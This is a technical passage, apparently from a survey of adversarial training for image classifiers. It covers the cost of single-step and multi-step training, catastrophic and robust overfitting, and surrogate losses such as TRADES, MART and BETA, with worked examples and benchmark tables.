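A forward pass computes the network's outputs, and a backward pass computes gradients. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so one training step takes about 3 units of computation if a forward pass takes 1. An attack needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, so its backward pass takes only about 1 unit.

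A ten-step attack therefore takes ten forward passes and ten backward passes, or 20 units. Training on the resulting image adds the usual 3 units, for a total of 23, which is nearly eight times the computation of an ordinary step. By the same count, FGSM training takes 2 + 3 = 5 units, or about 1.7 times the computation of an ordinary step.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate a ninefold cost in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* because they use the TRADES loss. The attack still takes 20 units, plus 1 for the clean predictions it compares against. The forward passes for the loss, on the clean and perturbed images, take 2 units, and the backward pass through both takes 4. The total is 27 units, compared with 3 for an ordinary step.

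Measured times can differ a lot from these counts. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 0.57 hours without attacks, 2.34 hours with ten-step PGD and 3.50 hours with TRADES, so PGD took about 4 times as long as training without attacks and TRADES about 6 times. On a much larger network, the same three methods took 2.67, 24.24 and 40.45 hours, which raised the ratios to about 9 and 15.

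### Free and fast training

Shafahi and colleagues (2019) noticed that one backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. Their "free" training repeats each batch several times in a row, often eight, and each time updates the weights with one gradient and the perturbation with the other. The next batch starts from the last batch's final perturbation. They divide the number of passes over the dataset by the number of repeats, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

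Shafahi and colleagues reported robustness comparable to PGD training on CIFAR-10, with training 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. On ImageNet, they reported 40% accuracy under PGD after two days of training on four graphics processors. One drawback is that their method computes each perturbation from gradients taken before the latest weight update, so the perturbation is always slightly out of date. Another is that the network makes eight updates in a row on the same images.

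Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to FGSM but started it from a random point. Their "fast" training adds uniform noise between −ε and ε, takes one step of 10/255 for a budget of 8/255, and clips the result to the budget. They reported 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 after six minutes of training, while free training took ten hours to reach the same level. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, they reported 43% after 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for free training. Part of the speedup came from a shorter training schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which also speed up other methods.

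In Pan and Yao's benchmark, which trains every method for 100 epochs (passes over the training set), free and fast training took almost the same time. Free training reached 44.34% accuracy under AutoAttack in 1,979 seconds, and fast training averaged 43.09% in 1,902 seconds. But the results of fast training varied by more than 5 points between random seeds, a sign of the failure that Wong and colleagues described.

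### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained with a single-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reproduced this with plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network kept classifying FGSM examples correctly. The collapse is more likely at larger perturbation budgets. De Jorge and colleagues found that FGSM training gave 54.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 6/255 and 0% at 8/255. The threshold also depends on the network and the data. VGG-16, an older design, did not collapse at 8/255 but did at 10/255, while an ImageNet classifier collapsed at 6/255.

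The cause is a breakdown of local linearity. FGSM uses the slope of the loss at one point to predict the loss at the edge of the budget, which works only if the slope stays roughly the same in between. Suppose that moving t brightness steps in the FGSM direction raises the loss by t − t²/8. The slope at the start is 1, so a linear forecast predicts a rise of 8 at the full budget of 8 steps. The loss actually peaks at t = 4, with a rise of 2, and is back to its original value at t = 8. FGSM therefore skips the peak and produces an image that is as easy as the original, while PGD, moving 2 brightness steps at a time, reaches the peak and stops there.

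Training on FGSM examples can create this shape, because it lowers the loss only at the points that FGSM reaches. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and tested it on FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was high for steps of about 6/255 but low for smaller steps, of about 2/255, in the same direction. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist perturbations of one size.

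Once the loss surface becomes curved, the single-step attack stops working and training has nothing to correct. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that single-step and multi-step perturbations raise the loss by similar amounts early in training, but later the single-step ones no longer raise it, because of gradient masking. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches and found that accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two consecutive checkpoints. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and of PGD (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, as one would expect if the network was by then effectively training on clean images.

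A weak test can miss the collapse completely. The accuracy of Pan's collapsed network rose to 86% under PGD with only three steps of 2/255. Evaluations of single-step training therefore need attacks with many steps, or AutoAttack.

Pan also looked at why training does not recover by itself, by moving the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. The gradient of the training loss therefore barely pushes the weights back towards the robust ones.

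### Noise and linearity penalties

Most remedies either vary the perturbations or straighten the loss surface. The single-step attacks have a common form, which de Jorge and colleagues write as

δ = ψ(η + α·sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x + η), y))),

where η is random noise, α is the step size and ψ is either clipping to the budget or no operation at all. FGSM has no noise and α = ε. Fast training draws noise from −ε to ε and clips.

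At a budget of 8/255, fast training moves each pixel value between 2/255 and 8/255 in the gradient's direction, with an average of about 6.9/255. FGSM always moves it by 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) saw these shorter perturbations as the main benefit of the random start, since a loss surface is closer to linear over short distances. They also showed that fast training still collapses at larger budgets.

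De Jorge and colleagues' method, N-FGSM, is hard to reconcile with that explanation. It draws noise from −2ε to 2ε, takes a step of ε and doesn't clip, so a single value can move by as much as 3ε. Its perturbations are larger than those of fast training, yet it avoided collapse at every ℓ∞ budget they tried on CIFAR-10, up to 24/255. The noise matters more than the size of the perturbation. With noise of up to ε and a step of 1.25ε, N-FGSM reached 49.68% accuracy under PGD. With the same noise and a step of 1.5ε, accuracy fell to zero, and larger steps needed more noise to keep training stable. Clipping makes the noise less effective because it often removes part of the gradient step, which leaves a perturbation closer to pure noise.

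Teymourian and colleagues propose that, in both methods, noise varies the size and direction of the perturbations, so the network can't lower its loss at one fixed distance while leaving it high closer to the original input.

GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, attacks the curvature directly. It adds to the loss the penalty

λ(1 − cos(∇ₓL(f_θ(x), y), ∇ₓL(f_θ(x + η), y))),

with η drawn at random from within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradients at the two points have the same direction, in which case one gradient step is a good guide to the whole neighbourhood. Training must differentiate this penalty with respect to the weights, and because the penalty already contains gradients, this takes a second round of differentiation. According to de Jorge and colleagues, GradAlign costs about three times as much as FGSM training.

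ELLE, by Rocamora and colleagues (2024), avoids the second differentiation. It picks two random points near the image and a third on the line between them, then penalizes the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated linearly from the losses at the other two. If the losses at the ends are 1.0 and 2.0, the interpolated value at the midpoint is 1.5, so an actual loss of 1.9 there gives a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16. This takes only three forward passes, but it did not prevent every failure. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, ELLE averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs.

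Pan and Yao reported these averages for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| Fast | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
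| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

Plain FGSM doesn't score zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. The single-step methods use weight averaging, as does the method in the last row, so that row is the fair comparison. LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training to prevent collapse, came within half a point of the last row in 37% of the time. N-FGSM almost matched GradAlign in about a third of the time, as de Jorge and colleagues had found.

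### New explanations and early warnings

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, attribute the onset of collapse to the combination of concentrated gradients and the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ step uses only the sign of the gradient, so it shifts every pixel value by the same amount, even if nearly all of the gradient is in a few of them. For a gradient of (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the step shifts the last three values as far as the first, although they contribute only 3% of the predicted rise in the loss. They measure concentration with the ratio (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which runs from 1 for a gradient in a single value to the number of values for a gradient spread evenly. When the ratio is low, their method moves the attack from the ℓ∞ norm towards ℓ2, which gives larger shifts to values with larger gradients.

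They started by observing that FGSM training collapsed with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but remained stable with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. An ℓ∞ perturbation that moves every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 443/255, nearly 14 times the 32/255 budget. De Jorge and colleagues saw collapse in the ℓ2 norm too, though mostly at budgets larger than researchers usually test. The size of the perturbation may therefore explain much of the difference.

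*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a network to respond to a hidden trigger. On this view, the single-step perturbation becomes a trigger that the network overfits to. That fits the finding that collapsed networks can classify FGSM examples more accurately than clean images.

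Teymourian and colleagues use the loss of linearity as a warning signal by comparing the pixel gradients at the start and end of the attack. The weight update can supply the end gradient with almost no extra computation. In one FGSM run, the cosine between the two gradients began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. Pan tracked a similar cosine, between the directions of the training attack and of PGD, and saw it decline over 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Both declines are too short to catch by checking only once per epoch.

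SORA, the training method of Teymourian and colleagues, uses this information to set the step size. It tracks how well the slope holds up along the attack, with a running average v of sign(g)ᵀg′/‖g‖₁, where g and g′ are the gradients before and after the step. If the loss is linear, v is 1. The largest step is then

α* = min(2ε, 0.02/(1 − v)),

or simply 2ε if v is 1 or more. At a budget of 8/255, a v of 0.9 allows the maximum of 16/255, a v of 0.5 allows about 10/255, and a v of 0 allows about 5/255. SORA then draws a random step between zero and α* for each value in the image. The estimate comes from earlier batches, so it adds almost nothing to the cost.

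SORA's advantage is clearest on less familiar data. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM only 1.90%, both at 8/255. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56% and N-FGSM 15.52%. Teymourian and colleagues kept one set of hyperparameters for each method. They also searched for better settings for the rival methods, but either found none that worked on PathMNIST or found ones that caused a significant drop on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. Success on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a single-step method is safe to use on other data.

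### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy acts on the weights and leaves the attack unchanged. When FGSM training collapsed, the running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan's method checks robust accuracy on held-out images after each epoch. If it has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with their average and continues training.

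The reset only works if the average stays robust. In plain FGSM training the average also loses robustness, but later, so Pan combined the reset with a loss that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it, and average accuracy with the reset was 50.45% under AutoAttack. The timing of the reset is critical. In one run, a threshold of 8 points triggered it early enough for training to finish at 50.61%. A threshold of 10 points triggered it one epoch later, when the collapse had already affected the average, and the run ended at 7.94%.

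Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. One collapsed run kept a high PGD accuracy on the held-out images while its test robustness disappeared, and the reset would not have detected the collapse.

### The quadratic upper bound

You and Lee keep the attack as it is and change the loss that training minimizes. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its curvature with respect to them never exceeds ½. Let Δ = f_θ(x + δ) − f_θ(x) be the change in the logits under a perturbation, p the predicted probabilities on the clean image, and y the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A second-order Taylor expansion then gives

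L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ≤ L(f_θ(x), y) + Δᵀ(p − y) + ¼‖Δ‖₂².

Training minimizes the right-hand side. The first term is the clean loss, the middle term penalizes logit changes that favour wrong classes, and the last term penalizes any logit change.

For example, suppose a two-class network gives a clean image the logits (1, −1), and the first class is correct. The clean loss is 0.13. If a perturbation changes the logits to (0, 0), the actual loss is 0.69 and the bound is 0.13 + 0.24 + 0.50 = 0.87. If it changes them to (−1, 1), the actual loss is 2.13 and the bound is 2.60. The bound exceeds the actual loss by 0.17 in the first case and 0.48 in the second, so it is a looser substitute when perturbations have large effects.

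On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the bound raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM and from 48.33% to 49.91% for ten-step PGD training. N-FGSM's training time grew from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. The gain for PGD shrank as the perturbation budget grew, from 2.1 points at 4/255 to 0.7 at 16/255. The bound applies only to the perturbation the attack found, so it can't make up for a failed search. With fast training, it lowered accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48%, which You and Lee attribute to misleading adversarial examples.

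### Whether one step is now enough

At 8/255, the best single-step methods now roughly match PGD training with weight averaging. Pan's method scored 50.45% on CIFAR-10, against 50.49% for PGD, and took about half as long. It was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100, with 27.15% against 26.90%, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 20.47% against 19.77%. However, Pan's method also includes penalties that the PGD baseline lacks, and You and Lee's results show that a better loss improves PGD training too, so the comparison doesn't establish that the extra attack steps are useless.

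At larger budgets, most of the evidence favours multi-step training. In 2020, *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* reported that one-step training did better than seven-step training under small ℓ2 attacks and worse under large ones. De Jorge and colleagues found that ten-step PGD training gave more robustness than every single-step method they tested, and the margin grew with the budget. At 16/255, the single-step methods N-FGSM and GradAlign had 19.0% and 18.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, respectively.

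You and Lee report the opposite at 16/255, with 34.97% for N-FGSM and 24.48% for PGD. Their N-FGSM figure is far above the 19.0% that its inventors measured, although the two papers used slightly different networks and schedules. You and Lee also give two different results for N-FGSM at 8/255, 45.17% and 48.98%, in separate comparisons. Their figures are therefore weak evidence that one-step training outperforms ten-step training at large budgets. Pan's results and the benchmark by Pan and Yao cover only 8/255, so they can't settle the disagreement.

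## Loss functions that stand in for the worst-case error

A better loss can raise robustness without changing the attack, as the quadratic upper bound did for PGD training. Robust accuracy depends only on whether each prediction is right or wrong, but training has to minimize a smoother substitute. Work on these substitutes has produced the most widely used variant of adversarial training, a prominent failure, and an argument that the attacker and defender should use different losses.

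### What a surrogate has to guarantee

The classification error on one image is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. A tiny change to the weights almost never changes this error, and when it does, the error jumps. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and gradient descent can't minimize the error directly. Training instead minimizes a surrogate loss, a function that stands in for the error and has useful gradients.

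A surrogate should be an upper bound on the error, so that a low loss guarantees few errors. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 meets this condition. A surrogate should also be calibrated, which means that minimizing the average loss gives the most accurate prediction. Suppose that 70% of a set of identical images belong to class +1 and 30% to class −1. With the hinge loss, a score of +1 has the lowest average loss, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Among scores that don't favour class +1, the lowest average is 1.0, at a score of zero. Predicting the less likely class therefore adds at least 0.4 to the average loss, and it raises the error rate by exactly 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7.

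It is less clear which losses remain calibrated once an attacker can perturb the images. Robey and colleagues cite two papers claiming that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack, and a third that disputes this.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived the TRADES loss by splitting the robust error in two:

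robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. The main CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES classified 84.92% of clean images correctly and 56.61% under a 20-step PGD attack. Its natural error was therefore 15.08%, and its boundary error was at least 28.31%.

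The derivation bounds each part separately. It assumes two classes, +1 and −1, a network that outputs a single score f(x), and a calibrated surrogate loss φ that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative.

1. The average of φ(f(x)y) limits how far the natural error can exceed the lowest possible error.
2. An image adds to the boundary error only if some allowed x′ reaches or crosses the boundary, which makes f(x)f(x′) zero or negative.
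3. In that case φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for any positive λ, so the average of its maximum over x′ is an upper bound on the boundary error.

The label y appears only in the first step. With more than two classes, the usual form of the loss is

L = −log p_y(x) + β max_{δ∈S} KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities, and β = 1/λ sets the weight of the second term. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k log(p_k/q_k) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists agree. The search for δ has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean image and its gradient there is zero.

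Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The clean loss is −log 0.9 = 0.105, and the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. The total loss, with the divergence multiplied by β, is 0.33 for β = 1 and 1.46 for β = 6. A less confident network, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, has a clean loss of 0.357 and a divergence of 0.022, for totals of 0.38 and 0.49. The first network has the lower loss at β = 1, and the second has the lower loss at β = 6. Standard adversarial training uses only the perturbed image, so it gives both networks the same loss, −log 0.6 = 0.51.

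Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 44.68% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01%. Raising it further to 5 increased accuracy under PGD to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy to 81.72%. The common setting is 6, which Teymourian and colleagues still used in 2026.

The theory supports the general form of the loss better than its details. Zhang and colleagues left out a function that converts surrogate loss into error and relied on tuning β to make up for it. They also describe their bound as tight, based partly on a test with handwritten ones and threes. In that test the bound exceeded the measured error by less than 0.007, but the error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error. Robey and colleagues add that the divergence term leaves the TRADES objective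 uncalibrated.

### MART and misclassified images

*Robust Alignment* (2026) points out that the TRADES penalty pulls the clean and perturbed predictions together even when the clean prediction is wrong. If the network classifies a clean image of a cat as a dog, the penalty is smaller when it also classifies the perturbed image as a dog.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested how much misclassified training images affect robustness. They adversarially trained a small network on CIFAR-10, then selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified without any attack and an equal number that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network, leaving one of the two sets unperturbed. Robustness dropped sharply when they left the misclassified images unperturbed, but only slightly when they left the correctly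 classified ones unperturbed. Attacking the misclassified images with weak FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference, while adding a divergence penalty to the loss on those images improved robustness considerably.

Their method, MART (misclassification aware adversarial training), therefore changes the loss and keeps the usual PGD attack on the cross-entropy. With x′ as the perturbed image, the loss is

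−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max_{k≠y} p_k(x′)) + λ KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) (1 − p_y(x)).

The first term is the cross-entropy on the perturbed image, so the true label always guides the perturbed prediction directly. The second term penalizes confidence in the strongest wrong class. The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives the divergence a weight of 0.8 if the correct class has a probability of 0.2 on the clean image, and 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. Wang and colleagues argue that a badly misclassified image may be too hard to classify correctly under attack, so the network should at least learn to give it a stable prediction. On an image the network classifies correctly, a changed prediction is already an error, so the extra penalty is largely redundant.

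In their tests on a ResNet-18, MART reached 55.57% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for standard adversarial training. They did not test with AutoAttack, which appeared the same year. Robey and colleagues later compared the methods under Auto-PGD and found a much smaller advantage, with 45.00% for MART, 44.36% for standard adversarial training and 43.34% for TRADES.

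### Adversarial logit pairing

An earlier attempt to make clean and perturbed predictions agree had failed publicly. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added to the cross-entropy a penalty on the squared distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its perturbed copy. They reasoned that ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to label a cat image and its perturbed copy as cats, but not to treat the two as more alike than images of two different cats.

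The method's reported accuracy on ImageNet at 16/255 was 27.9% under targeted attacks, in which the attacker aims for a chosen wrong class. The paper's own PGD-trained baseline had 3.9%, and the best earlier method had 1.5%. The attacks took at most ten steps.

Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD on the released model for up to 1,000 steps. Targeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. Accuracy was 0.1% when the attack could aim for any wrong class. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

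The released model had also been trained on clean images with the penalty, whereas the paper mainly recommended combining the penalty with adversarial training. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested that combination too. On Tiny ImageNet, with 400 attack steps and 100 restarts, adding the penalty to training on adversarial examples alone raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. When half the training images were clean and half adversarial, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether such gains came from real robustness or from a distorted loss surface that still hindered their attack.

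The penalty was misleading because a network can reduce it without becoming robust. It compares the clean image only with the perturbation that the attack found, so it also falls when harmful perturbations become harder to find. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that it was sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network, with a dip close to the image. PGD needed more steps as a result, but it still found harmful perturbations.

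The penalty also depends on the scale of the logits. If a perturbation changes them from (5, −5) to (3, −3), the squared distance is 8. Dividing all the logits by ten reduces it to 0.08 without changing any prediction. The cross-entropy limits this shrinkage, but *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) shows that logit pairing works partly by restraining the size of the logits.

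TRADES differs in that its attack maximizes the same divergence that training minimizes, but it still masks gradients with some random seeds. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, one CIFAR-100 network trained with β = 3 had 24.41% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another, trained with a different seed, had 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. In every configuration tested, all ten runs at β = 1 showed signs of gradient masking, while at most one in ten did at β = 6, the common setting.

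### Different losses for the attacker and the defender

Robey and colleagues locate the flaw in cross-entropy itself, or rather in the attacker's use of it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The real objective is the worst-case classification error, which the defender tries to lower and the attacker tries to raise.
2. The error has no useful gradients, so standard adversarial training gives both players an upper bound on it, such as cross-entropy.
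3. This is sound for the defender, because pushing an upper bound down limits the error beneath it.
4. It is unsound for the attacker, because an upper bound can rise while the error stays at zero.
5. Training on the perturbations that such an attacker finds therefore carries no guarantee of robustness.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11, one wrong class with 0.09 and the other eight with 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy therefore picks the first perturbation, which causes no error.

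However, the conclusion in step 5 is too strong. A low enough worst-case loss on an image still guarantees that the network is robust on that image. For cross-entropy, the loss must be below log 2, or about 0.69. There is no guarantee for images with a higher loss, which include every image an attacker can still get misclassified. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, those misclassified images are about half of the total for the small networks in these comparisons.

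Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximize z_j − z_y, the logit of a wrong class j minus that of the correct class y. An allowed perturbation causes an error exactly when it makes this difference positive for some j. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy on the perturbed images, so the two players have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

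They give an example in which only BETA succeeds. A linear classifier has the logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁), and the point (0, −1) belongs to the first class, with logits (1, 0, 0). The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest when the attacker moves straight up to (0, −0.2), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the prediction is still correct. BETA targets the third class and moves diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43), where the logits are (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and the classifier wrongly predicts the third class.

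As a test of finished models, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leaderboard models and ran about five times as fast. AutoAttack already contains attacks that target individual wrong classes, so the argument matters more for training. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method and reported these results for the best checkpoints:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD accuracy |
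|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 44.36% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 45.00% |
| BETA, 10 steps per class | 85.37% | 44.32% |
| BETA, 20 steps per class | 82.11% | 45.27% |

With ten steps, BETA matched PGD's robustness and had 1.7 points more clean accuracy. But it runs those ten steps for each of the nine wrong classes, so it needs 90 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for PGD, and would need 990 on CIFAR-100. Robey and colleagues also report that BETA prevents robust overfitting, a decline in robust test accuracy late in training.

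BETA's inventors made these measurements themselves. Mianjy and Arora's proof separately supports the principle, but they worked with two classes and did not replicate BETA. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from replacing cross-entropy with the divergence in MART's attack. Neither loss is the one BETA uses, but like the table, this result suggests that the attacker's loss isn't the main obstacle to robustness.

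### What the strongest recipes use

TRADES remains the usual choice. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists four leading recipes from 2023 to 2025 that use it, including the one by Bartoldson and colleagues. Huang, Chen and Lin also use it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten-step PGD and up to 50 million generated images.

With the data and network fixed, the choice of loss has a modest effect. The five robust accuracies in the table are within 2 points of each other. By comparison, one 2023 recipe on the leaderboard scored 67.31% under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-28-10 and 70.69% with the much larger WideResNet-70-16.

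The choice of loss may matter more when a network has been pretrained on other data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares TRADES with standard adversarial training on 40 pretrained networks and six datasets, generating perturbations the same way for both. TRADES did better overall, and significantly better on the largest networks, which had 80 to 90 million parameters. When a network had already been adversarially trained with one loss, fine-tuning it with the other sometimes improved the results further.

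## Why robust test accuracy falls late in training

A network is usually most robust partway through adversarial training. After that point, its accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. Researchers call this decline robust overfitting, and it also occurs when the TRADES loss replaces the standard adversarial training loss.

### The decline and how it differs from other overfitting

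Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a large network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD at 8/255. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The decline did not show up in the training loss or in clean accuracy, which rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period.

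Robust test accuracy fell by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.6 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a published robust network at a perturbation size of 4/255, and its robust accuracy fell by 22.8 points, although the final figure fluctuated by about 9 points between epochs. Robust accuracy also fell on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and with fast single-step training.

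Ordinary networks also fit their training data almost perfectly, but their test accuracy typically keeps improving as they do. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 ended with 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images, a gap of 41 points. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy stays below 10 points.

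Robust overfitting appears only on new images, under the same attack used in training. This distinguishes it from catastrophic overfitting, which a stronger attack reveals even on the training images. Single-step training that avoids catastrophic overfitting can still lead to robust overfitting.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy. With it, plain PGD training reached 57.7% under the 20-step attack used in the TRADES paper, slightly above the 56.6% reported there for TRADES. TRADES dropped to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the gains reported for newer algorithms over PGD training. Later AutoAttack results mostly support this conclusion. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, the best TRADES checkpoints were only 0.6 to 0.8 points ahead of the best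 PGD checkpoints.

### Four explanations

One explanation is that late training moves the weights into a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* measures sharpness by shifting the weights in random directions and generating new adversarial examples after each shift. The loss surface was flat up to the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 103, then grew sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. Earlier studies missed this link because they reused adversarial examples made for the unshifted weights. If sharpness causes the decline, flattening the loss surface should prevent it. The correlation doesn't explain why the surface becomes sharp.

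A second explanation is memorization. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, gave CIFAR-10 images random labels and found that TRADES could still reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on them, so a network can memorize adversarial examples whose labels follow no pattern. They argue that with true labels, networks memorize images near the decision boundary, where full confidence in one class is unjustified. If so, the same images should be hard for different networks. When they ranked the training images by adversarial loss for two separately trained networks, the rankings had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order.

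*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* links memorization to the learning rate, since smaller updates let the network draw finer boundaries around individual images. The experiments tested later checkpoints of a network on adversarial examples that it had misclassified at epoch 60. Without a learning-rate cut, these checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of the examples correctly, but after a cut they classified most of them correctly, and robust overfitting began.

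*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* also describes how this memorization could reduce accuracy on other images. Suppose an attack adds faint dog-like patterns to a cat image, and the network memorizes the result as a cat. The network now treats some dog-like patterns as evidence for cats, which makes real dogs easier to turn into cats. As predicted, when the network had often mistaken training images of one class for another before the learning-rate cut, it mistook test images of the second class for the first more often afterwards. Overfitting doesn't require a cut, though. SVHN training started with a lower learning rate and overfitted before any cut, and smoother schedules only made the decline more gradual.

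The third explanation is that adversarial training creates wrong labels. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, point out that a perturbation can make an image more ambiguous while its label stays the same. If a group of perturbed cat images would properly be cats with probability 90% and dogs with probability 10%, labelling them all as cats amounts to about 10% label noise. For perturbations computed with the true class probabilities, they derive a lower bound on the share of wrong labels,

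p_e ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(σ_m/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here q is the average probability that the clean images truly have their assigned labels, N is the number of images, L limits the slope of the true-class probability, and σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvature. For small ε, the bound grows with the budget and shrinks as the images become clearer.

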